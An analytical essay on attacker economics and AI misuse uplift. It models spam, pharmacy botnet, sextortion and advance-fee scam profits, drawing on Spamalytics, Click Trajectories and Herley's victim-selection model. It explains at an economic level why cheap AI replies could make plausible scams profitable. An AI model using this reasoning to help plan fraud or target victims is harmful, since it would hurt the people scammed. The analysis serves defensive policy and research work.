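# Attacker economics and the limits of AI misuse uplift

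## How attacks earn money and what limits them

Cybercrime for profit is the use of computers and networks to take money from others illegally. It includes spam for counterfeit pills, letters promising a share of an inheritance, theft from online bank accounts, and ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Since the late 2000s, security researchers have studied these activities as businesses, counting the messages criminals send, the people who answer, the payments that clear, and the fees and wages criminals pay. They assume that someone who is after money will drop an attack that costs more than it brings in.

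Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, speech, images or computer code on request, has made several of the criminal's inputs very cheap. Many people conclude that crime must grow to match. CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime*, an advocacy group's article from January 2026, makes this case, arguing that AI automates work that used to take administrative and intellectual effort and so has shifted the balance of risk and reward in the criminal's favour. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, goes further, calling skilled labour "the main constraint on attack volume" and arguing that AI is now removing it.

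This reasoning holds only if the input that became cheaper was the one limiting the attack. CivAI acknowledges a counterexample in its article: most stolen data has gone largely unexploited because criminals find it hard to profit from. A tool that stole more data would have done little for them. CivAI expects AI to help with the profiting as well, which may be right, but that claim concerns a different input and needs its own evidence.

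### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is the extra harm, or extra attacker success, that AI causes compared with what the same attackers would manage without it. Researchers also use the word more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that it most often means any change in human performance that comes from access to AI. The paper avoids the term as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that studies do not always find. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses something close to the stricter sense, in which a developer estimates the risk with its AI assistant in use and subtracts the estimated risk that existed anyway.

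The baseline is everything attackers can already do with existing tools, purchased services and hired labour, so it depends on who the attacker is. In one of the nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), an amateur with limited expertise, several days and a budget of up to $1,000 diverts a company's invoice payments. The baseline for that person includes whatever $1,000 buys from other criminals, which is quite a lot. If an estimate leaves this out, it credits AI with things the amateur could have bought. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against the opposite mistake of comparing a new AI model only with the models already available, since every release could then look like a small step while the total risk climbed.

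### The profit equation

Two more terms are necessary. The conversion rate is the share of people contacted who end up paying, installing something or otherwise complying. Cash-out is the work of turning stolen funds or access into money the criminal can keep and spend. An attacker's profit is then:

profit = N × d × r × q × V × k − (N × m + N × d × r × h + F)

| Term | Meaning | Value in an invented example |
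|---|---|---|
| N | messages attempted | 1,000,000 |
| d | share delivered | 20% |
| r | share of those reached who reply | 0.1% |
| q | share of repliers who pay | 1% |
| V | loss per victim | $2,000 |
| k | share the criminal keeps after cash-out | 50% |
| m | cost per message | $0.0005 |
| h | cost of handling one reply | $5 |
| F | fixed costs, such as tools and skill | $300 |

The example is made up to keep the arithmetic easy, and real spam often gets a far lower response rate. The price per message is realistic, though. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) cites a 2011 finding that spam services charged roughly $100 to $500 per million emails.

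Filters stop 800,000 of the million messages. Of the 200,000 people reached, 200 reply and two pay. Those two lose $4,000 in total, of which the criminal receives $2,000 after cash-out. Sending the messages costs $500, answering the 200 replies costs $1,000, and fixed costs are $300, which leaves a profit of $200.

If a chatbot takes over this criminal's correspondence and h falls from $5 to $0.50, the handling bill drops to $100 and profit rises to $1,100. If the AI instead writes the opening message for free, profit barely changes, because m is mostly the price of sending and one text can serve for all one million messages. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a 2015 survey of the criminal economy by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, reports that freelancers charged $2 to $4 for an English article of a few hundred words. Free writing would therefore save the criminal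 about $4 out of total costs of $1,800.

Better writing could also change how people respond, and here the details matter. Doubling q, so that four of the 200 repliers pay, lifts profit to $2,200. Doubling r lifts it only to $1,200, since every extra reply costs $5 to answer. And if the new message doubled the replies by attracting only people who would never pay, the criminal would lose $800. The reason is easier to see with the terms regrouped:

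profit = N × [d × r × (q × V × k − h) − m] − F

The inner bracket is the value of an average reply, $10 of kept money minus $5 of handling costs. A fall in q, V or k, or a rise in h, reduces that margin on every reply. If k drops from 50% to 40%, for example because launderers raise their fees, the $200 profit becomes a $200 loss.

### How much a cheaper task saves

There is a quick rule for judging claims that AI makes some criminal task ten or a hundred times cheaper. If AI divides by x the cost of a task that makes up share s of total cost, the total falls to

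1 − s + s/x

of what it was. In the example, handling replies is $1,000 out of $1,800, so s is about 0.56. Making it ten times cheaper brings total cost down to half, or $900. Making it entirely free would still leave 44% of the bill. For a task that is 5% of costs, no value of x can save more than 5%. (Computer engineers use the same formula, under the name Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster.)

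The rule's main weakness is its assumption that the attacker keeps doing the same thing to the same targets. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explain why with a simpler profit equation for exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The value of an exploit is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. Breaking an application with 10,000 users costs less than breaking one with ten million, but not a thousand times less. So attackers have concentrated on popular software and treated all their victims alike, because studying each of so many took too much human time.

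Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can do some of that studying and flaw-finding. Carlini and colleagues argue that lower development costs make obscure software worth attacking, and that being able to read a victim's files cheaply lets the attacker tailor the demand to that person. In the terms above, F falls and V rises, so attacks that used to lose money become profitable. An estimate that counted only savings on existing attacks would miss these new ones.

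### Skill for sale

How much F can fall depends on how high it was before AI, and for many common attacks it was already low. Few criminals carry out a whole attack themselves. Thomas and colleagues divide the trade into profit centres, which take money from victims, and support centres, which sell services to other criminals. In their example, a spammer sells replica handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys fake accounts from a merchant, who has paid for internet addresses to hide behind, workers to solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated programs) and phone numbers to pass text-message checks. A separate business takes the card payments and arranges delivery of the bags. The spammer gets a commission, which is a real-world example of k and ran from 30% to 50% of each sale in the spam trade.

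Prices in the same survey were low. A year's use of Blackhole, for a time the leading exploit kit (a bundle of ready-made attacks on web browsers), cost about $1,500. A thousand infected computers in the United States or Britain cost $100 to $180, and human workers solved a thousand CAPTCHAs for a dollar or two. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, trace these services to early tools that were hard to use. A side business grew up in helping buyers run them, and sellers eventually found it more profitable to rent out the tool and the help together. They write that most cybercrime now relies on pre-made resources. This counts against the claim in *Sovereign by necessity?* that skilled labour was the main constraint, at least for common attacks.

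It does not refute the claim, because the market lacked some of the services an attacker needs. *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) examined 44,000 listings and more than 564,000 transactions on eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017. Cash-out was the largest category, but its best sellers were card numbers and guides to making money, and someone who buys a guide still has to do the work. The listings included no offers of "customer service", meaning dealing with victims. Services sold to other criminals brought in only about $8 million over the whole period, while the FBI put ransomware revenue above $1 billion for 2016 alone. If newcomers could have bought all the parts of a ransomware business, sales of those parts should have grown much faster than they did. Some of the missing trade surely took place elsewhere, through subscriptions or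 between people who knew each other. Still, the lack of customer service suggests one place where AI might help attackers, since a chatbot can answer people.

Scammers now buy AI tools along with their other supplies. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, Burns Koven (2026) told a United States Senate committee that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis sees scammers using cryptocurrency to buy social media profiles, mass-texting tools, lists of targets, deepfake software and laundering. Scams with visible payments to AI vendors took in $3.2 million each on average, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the rest. This gap does not measure the uplift from AI, because big operations buy more of everything, and the figures therefore mix the effect of the purchase with the size of the buyer. The same data show implausibly large gaps for other purchases. Scams that bought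 phishing kits (ready-made fake websites and the tools to run them) were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective.

### Four kinds of limit

In practice, the terms of the profit equation get worse as N grows. If they stayed constant, profit would have no ceiling. The invented campaign clears $500 per million messages before fixed costs, so a billion messages would bring in nearly half a million dollars. Instead, d falls as filters learn to recognise the campaign, and k falls as banks freeze accounts. Rival criminals also work through the same pool of victims, so each attempt returns less, an effect called saturation. The binding limit is whichever scarce input stops the growth, and while it binds, easing anything else changes little.

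An attack is cost-bound when criminals know how to carry it out but the labour or money each attempt requires holds them back. The binding term is usually h, sometimes m. AI can directly ease this limit. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes fraud centres using voice chatbots to screen victims in bulk, so that human operators talk only to the promising ones.

An attack is skill-bound when few people have the expertise for it and nobody sells a substitute. The limiting factor is then F, which is effectively infinite for most would-be attackers. Finding new flaws in well-defended software has long been the standard example, and the argument of *Sovereign by necessity?* is strongest here.

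In a distribution-bound attack, the difficulty is d, getting past filters, platforms and inattention to reach people. Defenders can make this harder. When Google began asking new accounts for a working phone number, the black-market price of a thousand accounts rose from about $30 to $500, according to Thomas and colleagues, though sellers later found cheaper ways to get foreign SIM cards. Europol reports that criminals buy SIM cards in bulk where registration is lax, then carry them to SIM farms, racks of devices that send texts and place calls through thousands of cards at once. In October 2025, police arrested a Latvian network that rented out such a service and found 1,200 devices and 40,000 cards. The service was behind more than 49 million online accounts. A language model can write the text messages for a SIM farm, but it can't supply the physical cards.

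Last, an attack is cash-out-bound when the proceeds are hard to extract and launder. Nurmi and colleagues found that access to an infected computer, including saved passwords, sold for a median of $5 on one large market, presumably because little of that access is easy to turn into money. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) argues that scripts and fake accounts get cheaper per unit as an operation grows, but merchant accounts and money mules (people whose accounts receive and pass on stolen money) do not, since each needs its own recruitment or identity check. A large, cheap fraud therefore has to move its proceeds through a few merchant accounts and mules.

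He and Loh tested the idea that the money converges on two past incidents. In one, fake accounts were abusing promotional discounts, and only 16% of the accounts flagged by a crude warning sign were fraudulent. When He and Loh looked for merchants where flagged accounts were concentrated, more than 91% of the accounts they caught were fraudulent, which could only work if the money was converging. Two incidents are a small sample, and He and Loh expect the pattern to weaken where cryptocurrency exchanges apply lax controls.

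That exception may be growing. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and that Chinese-language networks that launder for others handled $16.1 billion of it. If criminals can hire such a network, cashing out may no longer limit them. They may instead be short of people to talk to victims, and AI can relieve that shortage.

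A limit can also reduce how much a chatbot adds to a criminal's income. Suppose the criminal in the invented example has a single mule account, which the bank will freeze once $4,000 has passed through it. The payments from the two original victims already reach that amount. A chatbot still saves $900 on correspondence, but if it also persuades two more people to pay, the criminal can't collect their money without another mule.

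## Pharmacy spam: nearly free messages, scarce delivery and payment

Researchers have measured most of the terms in the profit equation for one real spam campaign. In March and April 2008, computer scientists in San Diego and Berkeley took control of part of a working criminal network and tracked what happened to almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) write in *Spamalytics* that they knew of no well-documented conversion rate for spam, and that the only obvious way to measure one was to act as a spammer.

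### Inside the Storm botnet

Storm was a botnet, a network of computers that criminals had infected and could command remotely. Its operators issued orders from a few master servers. Some infected computers, called workers, fetched the orders, sent the spam and reported which addresses had accepted it. Others, called proxies, relayed traffic between the workers and the master servers. Storm turned any infected machine that outsiders could reach over the internet into a proxy, so the researchers infected eight machines of their own. Over the experiment, 75,869 workers connected to these proxies.

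The researchers could now edit every command that passed through their proxies. In the pharmacy campaign, they changed the links to point to a near-exact copy of the shop that Storm was advertising. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but pressing "Checkout" produced an error page, so the site never took a name or a card number. The researchers also added their own test addresses to the delivery lists to see which messages reached an inbox, and deleted those addresses from the workers' reports so that the operators wouldn't notice.

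Many of the visitors to a site advertised by spam are crawlers, automated programs that security companies and researchers use to inspect it. Each pharmacy link carried a unique code. Kanich and colleagues excluded any visitor who arrived without a code, any internet address that used several, and any visitor whose software loaded neither images nor scripts. Crawlers accounted for about 10% of the addresses that arrived with a valid code but made 87% of the non-image requests, so counting raw requests would have inflated interest about eightfold.

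| Stage | Pharmacy emails | Per million attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 1,000,000 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 238,000 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 30 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.08 |

The 28 shopping carts totaled $2,731.88, just under $100 each, and all but one were for male-enhancement products. Revenue was $7.86 per million messages.

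A mail server can accept a message that its recipient never sees. In the test accounts, Gmail let about 68 pharmacy messages per million into the inbox, Yahoo about 17 and Hotmail none. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through about 1,300 per million. The whole campaign drew 30 visits per million messages, so Gmail and Yahoo users can hardly have made many of them. Kanich and colleagues found many small mail domains with no effective filtering, and most of the visitors presumably had accounts there.

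Many mail providers also refused messages because of the machine that sent them. Of the 40,864 workers that sent delivery reports, 81% appeared on a single widely used blacklist of spam senders, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any orders. Half of those listed afterward were added within an hour and a half.

### Less revenue than the price of sending

Spammers who rented a botnet paid a little under $80 per million messages, according to the trade report that Kanich and colleagues cite. That is ten times what the messages earned in sales. Pharmacy spammers also usually received only a share of those sales, because they worked on commission for an affiliate programme, which supplied the shop, the pills and the card processing. If the spammer kept half of each sale, the income was $3.93 per million messages, a twentieth of the price of sending them.

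Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the botnet's owners were themselves the pharmacy spammers and paid nobody for delivery. The campaign used address lists much like those of the spam that spread Storm itself, which only the owners would have sent. If the owners were the spammers, m was close to zero and the main cost was F, the labour of building and running the botnet, which the researchers guess took two or three good programmers.

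The eight proxies handled roughly 1.5% of Storm's workers. Kanich and colleagues scale up from this sample to estimate that the whole botnet's pharmacy campaign took in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active. At the active-day rate, a campaign that never paused would take in $3.5 million a year, half of which would go to the affiliate programme. A security specialist at IBM had put the takings at millions of dollars a day.

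These estimates rest on 28 attempted purchases. Chance alone could easily have produced 19 or 40, though even 40 would have brought in only about $11 per million messages. Actual revenue could have been lower, because no purchase was completed and some of the cards might have failed, or higher, because the experiment could not count repeat customers. CCIED's *Spamalytics*, the project's web page, cautions readers against applying the rates to other campaigns, and rates differed widely even between campaigns sent by the same botnet. Its fake greeting cards, which asked people to download a program, infected one machine per 265,000 messages, while the pharmacy spam produced one attempted purchase per 12.5 million. About one in ten visitors to the infection sites ran the program, while only one in 376 visitors to the pharmacy reached the checkout.

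### Who processed the payments

Buyers paid by card, so each programme needed a bank willing to accept card payments on its behalf. To trace these payments for *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, grouped the shops behind them by affiliate programme, and placed more than 100 orders for pills, replica watches and pirated software. They identified the merchant's bank for 76 of the orders. Three of the 13 banks they found handled the payments for over 95% of the goods that spam advertised. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places the three in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis.

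Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domain names. But a new domain cost as little as a dollar, and spammers could replace a web host the same day. Levchenko and colleagues found no payment provider that would open an account for such a merchant in under five days, and a direct account with a bank could take weeks. In the four months after the study, several programmes changed banks, but only one bank appeared that was not already in the data.

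Two rival Russian pharmacy businesses later hacked each other, and their leaked records showed journalists and researchers how much money passed through these banks. McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *PharmaLeaks* (2012), checked the databases for orders they had placed themselves and found all of them there. The three programmes in the leak had sold more than $185 million of goods. SpamIt, which catered to email spammers, took $92 million from about 535,000 customers in just under three years, through 484 affiliates. Given those sales, the estimate of $3.5 million a year for Storm looks plausible.

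Few spammers got rich from pharmacy spam. Savage (2013), in slides on the same research, reports that a tenth of affiliates brought in about 80% of programme revenue. If that split held at SpamIt, the 436 affiliates outside the top tenth would have averaged about $42,000 each in sales over the period. At a 40% commission, they would have earned less than $6,000 a year, before paying for any botnet.

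From 2011, card companies and the owners of counterfeited brands targeted the shops' ability to take card payments. A brand owner would buy something from an offending shop, and the card network would use the transaction to identify the shop's bank and demand that it close the account, under threat of fines. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes over two years. A focused campaign severely reduced card sales of counterfeit software. The effort against pharmacies was less careful and did less damage, but some programmes closed, others turned to riskier ways of taking payment, and fewer orders went through.

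A merchant whose account was closed had to wait for a new one and could also lose all the money the processor was holding back. Processors commonly held 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds. SpamIt sold about $2.6 million worth of goods a month, so on those terms processors would have been holding between $0.8 million and $1.6 million of its money at any time.

Virus Bulletin had warned in 2011 that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. The warning was partly right. Krebs (2012), in *PharmaLeaks*, a blog post about the study of that name, cites figures from the security company Symantec showing that spam's share of email had recently hit historic lows but had been rising slowly since April 2012. By 2016, according to a talk abstract from USENIX (2016), a computing association, merchants selling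 counterfeits relied on specialised "bullet-proof" card processors to stay profitable.

### Sextortion: the same channel with easier payment

Bitcoin let spammers collect payment without a bank. In sextortion spam, the sender falsely claims to have filmed the recipient through a hacked webcam and demands bitcoin for keeping quiet. This scam needs no shop, no pills to post and no affiliate programme to share the money with. In *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019) started from 4.34 million such emails that a spam filter had caught between October 2018 and February 2019. They extracted the bitcoin addresses, used the public transaction record to find other addresses controlled by the same parties, and removed transfers that did not look like victims paying.

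That left between 2,252 and 2,346 payments over 11 months, worth $1.30 million to $1.35 million, or about $577 each. One group or person probably controlled the addresses that received 88% of the money. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues assume that the senders rented a botnet for $10,000 a month, or $110,000 in total, which leaves a profit of about $1.2 million before the cost of converting the bitcoin into ordinary money.

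A conversion rate can't be calculated from the study, because the filter stopped every email in the sample. The people who paid had received other copies, and nobody knows how many of those there were. The assumed rental would have bought 1.1 billion messages, which allows a rough estimate. At that volume, revenue would have been about $1,200 per million messages, some 150 times the figure for pharmacy spam, because payments would have been 25 times as frequent per message and six times as large. The senders also shared none of the revenue with a programme. If they sent ten times as many messages, revenue would fall to about $120 per million, which is still 15 times the pharmacy figure and more than the $100 per million that the rental cost.

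The writing was often poor, and one version blamed its bad grammar on the sender's nationality. By 2018, spammers had already sent the threat in about a dozen languages and adjusted the price, asking for an average of $745 in English and $249 in Spanish. They reused the same bitcoin addresses across versions, so they had no good way of learning which wording or price worked best. AI could have helped them write better threats, but they hadn't even used more addresses to learn from the threats they were already sending.

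### What free, fluent text would have changed

A modern language model would have let Storm's owners write emails for free in 2008, but, as in the invented example, this would have left the cost per message, m, almost unchanged. Their cost of handling replies, h, was already close to zero because the affiliate programme dealt with customers. Better emails would not have changed the price of the pills (V) or the commission (k), or made a bank willing to take the programme's business.

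Better wording might have brought more visitors. If it had doubled r and the same share of visitors had bought, revenue would have doubled to about $16 per million messages. A spammer on a 50% commission would then have earned $8 per million, so one who paid $80 to send them would still have lost money. Storm's owners, who paid no such fee, could have earned up to $1.75 million more a year. The uplift from the same text therefore depends on who controls delivery. A doubling also seems optimistic for this product, because nearly everyone who tried to buy wanted the same kind of pill, and people who want it need little more than a link and a price.

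The share of visitors who bought, q, depended mostly on the shop, which the programme designed. A chatbot on the site might have raised q, though programmes already ran customer service.

AI's effect on delivery, d, is harder to judge. Some filters learn to recognise wording, and a language model can write every message differently. At Gmail, getting 1% of messages into the inbox instead of 0.007% would have multiplied delivery by about 143. But spammers had been fighting content filters without AI for years. Storm's workers built a distinct message for each address from templates and word lists, and the sextortion senders varied their words and misspelled some on purpose. Better writing also doesn't help a message get past a blacklist that blocks the sending machine.

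The remaining term is F. If the main cost of Storm was paying two or three good programmers, an AI that writes code would have saved its owners more money than an AI that writes emails.

### Reaching people in 2025 and 2026

Spammers have since adopted AI for writing. In June 2025 the email security company Barracuda, working with researchers at Columbia University, estimated that by April of that year AI was generating 51% of the spam in its sample, up from almost none before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. More importantly, the sample consisted of mail that Barracuda had already detected, so while it is good evidence that spammers find AI convenient, it doesn't show how much more of their mail gets through.

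Mail providers have put more weight on who is sending. Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders in February 2024. Microsoft followed in May 2025, requiring domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer accounts to pass three identity checks. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure deserves some caution because Google is describing its own product, but it fits what the researchers saw in their test accounts in 2008.

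Criminals have responded partly by bypassing email, using the SIM farms in Europol's report or "SMS blasters". An SMS blaster is a portable radio that imitates a phone mast. Nearby phones connect to it and receive texts that bypass the phone company's filters. In June 2025 a London court jailed a man who had driven one around the city for several days, trying to reach tens of thousands of people, according to the banking trade body UK Finance. Someone has to buy the device and drive it around, and it only reaches phones close to the car.

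The largest channel may be social media advertising, which anybody with a payment card can buy. *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*, published by Reuters in November 2025, described internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta had projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, some $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Its staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year. The company barred advertisers only if its systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or more, and charged higher rates to suspicious advertisers below that threshold. A Meta spokesman called the 10% estimate rough and overly inclusive.

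Dividing the $7 billion by the number of advertisements gives a price of roughly $1,300 per million views, about 16 times what spammers paid to send a million emails in 2008. Most of those emails never reached a person, whereas an advertisement appears on somebody's screen. Scammers who pay that much presumably earn it back. Better words, pictures and video could be worth a good deal to them here, because the platform already handles delivery and every extra click comes from an audience they have paid for. Meta can also directly affect what fraud costs, through the price it charges and how certain it must be before it bans an advertiser. After the Reuters report, two US senators asked federal regulators to investigate the company, and in December 2025 the US Virgin Islands sued it over scam advertising.

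## Advance-fee letters: the cost of answering people who never pay

In an advance-fee scam, a criminal promises someone a large sum of money and asks for a smaller payment to release it. The best-known version is an email from a supposed official, lawyer or heir who needs help moving a fortune out of Nigeria. If someone agrees to help, the scammer soon asks them to pay a processing fee or an unexpected tax, and then asks for another payment. The fortune doesn't exist, and the scammer keeps the fees. The scam is also called the 419 scam, after a section of the Nigerian criminal code.

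Sending these letters is as cheap as sending pharmacy spam, but answering the replies is expensive. Storm's owners could leave their customers to an affiliate programme, but an advance-fee scammer has to write back to everyone who responds, sometimes for weeks. This makes h large in the profit equation, and q is small because most of these people never pay.

Most people recognise the story in the traditional letter at once. A scammer who wanted more replies could claim to be writing from Portugal or New Jersey. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) suggests that scammers keep the story because more replies would lose them money.

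### Choosing whom to pursue

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, divides people into viable targets, who would pay if the scammer pursued them, and everyone else. The scammer can't tell for certain who is viable without trying. Victim density, D, is the viable share of the population. Pursuing a viable target brings a net gain of G, and pursuing anyone else costs C and brings in nothing. Herley calls these wasted pursuits false positives, as when a medical test flags a healthy patient. In the profit equation's notation, C is h and G is V × k − h.

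A scammer who pursued all N people in a population would earn

N × [D × G − (1 − D) × C]

which is positive only if D is greater than C/(G + C). If one person in 100 is viable, a victim has to bring in more than 99 times the cost of a wasted conversation. Herley guesses that perhaps one person in 10,000 would fall for the Nigerian story, or far fewer. At that density, with conversations costing $20 each, pursuing everybody would pay only if the average victim brought in about $200,000.

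So the scammer has to be selective. Suppose some clue, such as where people live or how they respond, lets the scammer give each person a score and pursue only those above a cut-off. Let t be the share of viable people above the cut-off (the true positive rate) and f the share of everyone else above it (the false positive rate). The scammer now earns

N × [D × t × G − (1 − D) × f × C]

Lowering the cut-off raises both t and f. A graph of t against f for every possible cut-off is called an ROC curve, short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar. The curve climbs steeply at first, because the people with the highest scores are disproportionately viable, and flattens as the scammer moves on to less promising ones. The scammer should keep lowering the cut-off until the gain from a few more viable targets, D × G × Δt, only just covers the cost of the extra false positives,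 (1 − D) × C × Δf. At that point the slope of the curve is

Δt/Δf = [(1 − D)/D] × (C/G)

If victims are rare or conversations are expensive, this number is high, and the scammer has to stop on the steep early part of the curve. By then he has pursued very few people, including very few who would have paid.

In Herley's main example, the score ranks a randomly chosen viable person above a randomly chosen non-viable one 90% of the time. A victim brings in nine times what a wasted pursuit costs.

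| Victim density | Slope at best cut-off | Viable people pursued | Others pursued | Victims per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 81.8% | 18.2% | 818 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 34.0% | 1.3% | 34 |

When the share of people who are viable falls tenfold, the number of victims falls about 24-fold, because the scammer also gives up on most of the viable people who remain. The effect is stronger when viable people are rarer. With the same score and a gain of 100 times the cost, a drop from one viable person in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold.

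### How a bad letter can earn more

A scammer who emails strangers knows little about them and answers nearly everyone who replies, so the letter has to filter out people who won't pay. A tale of corrupt officials and secret millions puts off people who have seen it before, look it up online or ask a sensible relative. Those who still reply are unusually likely to pay. Herley accepts that a more believable letter would find more victims, but argues that it would also attract so many people who later back out that the scammer would make less money.

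Suppose a scammer sends two letters, and a million people read each one. The scammer nets $1,000 from each victim after cash-out. We leave out the cost of sending because it is the same for both letters.

| | Implausible letter | Plausible letter |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 5,000 |
| People who pay | 5 | 20 |
| Money kept | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Profit if a reply costs $20 to handle | $3,000 | −$80,000 |
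| Profit if a reply costs $0.20 to handle | $4,980 | $19,000 |

If handling each reply costs $20, the plausible letter loses the scammer a lot of money, but at 20 cents it earns nearly four times as much as the implausible one. The plausible letter brings in 4,900 more replies and $15,000 more, or about $3 per extra reply, so the scammer should switch to it once handling a reply costs less than that. The 15 additional victims would always have believed a more plausible letter, but they were safe while it was too expensive to answer the thousands of people who wouldn't pay in order to find them.

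Herley's curve suggests how large the change could be. Suppose that 100 people in a million are viable targets worth $2,000 each. If a pursuit costs $20, profit is highest where the curve's slope is about 100. The scammer pursues 290 people who won't pay to find five who will, and makes about $4,500. If a pursuit costs 20 cents, profit is highest where the slope is about 1. The scammer then pursues 182,000 people who won't pay, finds 82 who will, and makes more than $125,000. The number of victims rises 16-fold and the number of conversations more than 600-fold. This assumes that the scammer can reach all those people, has enough mule accounts for 82 payments, and has no rivals writing to the same people.

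Cheap replies also reduce the scammer's risk. Herley points out that a scammer who finds one victim per 1,000 pursuits on average still has a 37% chance of finding none in the first 1,000. That unlucky start costs $20,000 at $20 per pursuit, which would drive out most newcomers, but only $200 at 20 cents. The scammer also has to learn which people are worth pursuing, and Herley describes a Catch-22 in which only someone who has already found many victims can recognise the next one. Cheap conversations would make it much less expensive to gain that experience.

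A few months after ChatGPT appeared, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argued in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that the work of persuading people limits human-run scams, and that many more people would fall for a subtle, flexible chatbot scammer than for someone claiming to be the king of Nigeria. The software engineer Manish Goregaokar takes a similar view in the 2026 Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*. He warns that people who have felt safe because they would never fall for the Nigerian prince scam can no longer rely on that.

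### Is the letter really a filter?

Herley's evidence about the letters is thin. On one website that catalogues scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries, but these percentages don't measure whether the emails work. The anthropologist Radu Umbres makes this objection in *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* (Cognition and Culture). He suggests that beginners may be sending most of the Nigerian letters with little success, while a few better letters make most of the money. Beginners would then be using the familiar story, which he calls "the weapon of the weak scammer", because they have nothing better.

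Umbres also has simpler explanations for why the story persists. The early scammers were Nigerian, and their friends and relatives copied what had worked. Some victims travel to check that the deal is real, and a scammer can more easily arrange a fake meeting with a minister at home than in Romania. Umbres proposes testing this by finding out where the senders really are. If many scammers outside Nigeria pretended to be there, despite the extra trouble, that would support Herley's explanation, though not conclusively, because outsiders might also be copying a famous scam.

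Some later evidence supports the idea of the weak scammer. For *The gift of the gab* (2019), Van Der Zee, Clayton and Anderson posed as tenants and held 44 email conversations with people who advertised non-existent British flats and wanted a deposit before any viewing. Nearly all the conversations contained repeated language mistakes, which could in principle filter out people who would never pay. But in a quarter of them the scammer never made clear how to pay or how much. No scammer would do that on purpose, since it loses people who are ready to send money. *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams* (2015) reported that 419 scams were becoming more targeted and believable, which increased their yield. This is consistent with Herley's model if better targeting raises the density of victims among the people contacted, but it means that an absurd letter was not always the best choice, even before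 chatbots.

Herley's model also assumes that scammers put their effort where they expect a return, and this part has held up better. Robinson and Edwards (2024) tested something close to it in *Fraudsters target the elderly*. They used software to answer scam emails in the style of four characters, assigned at random, and drew 296 fraudsters into conversation. The kind elderly woman received significantly more engagement than the control replies. So scammers do seem to sort the people who answer them, whether or not they designed the letter for that purpose.

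The dispute affects what we should expect AI to change. If Herley is right, a well-written letter is a bad investment until it is cheap to answer the people who respond, so free text alone adds little. If Umbres is right, many scammers would have sent better letters years ago had they been able to write them, so free text helps them immediately. Cheap replies would help scammers in either case, because they could afford to talk to people who will probably never pay.

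### How much of the work scammers have automated

Scammers were saving labour before they had chatbots. All seven rental scammers who had several conversations with Van Der Zee and colleagues reused scripted emails, and more than half sent some without adding the victim's name. Chen, Wang and Edwards (2022), in *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud*, found that only 42% of the conversations their software started were mainly with a human. The baseline for h is therefore the cost of a person pasting from a script, with automatic replies for some early messages. A chatbot saves less against that baseline than against a person writing every email.

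The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which investigates and bans criminals who use its products. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and talking to victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian operation that had automated the start of the process. Its social media advertisements for a fake dating agency led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a receptionist. Human staff, helped by ChatGPT and some automation, then took over on Telegram and pressed the men for a series of growing payments. This is close to what the model predicts, because the chatbot deals with the many people who will mostly drop out and the operation saves its staff for those who have shown interest.

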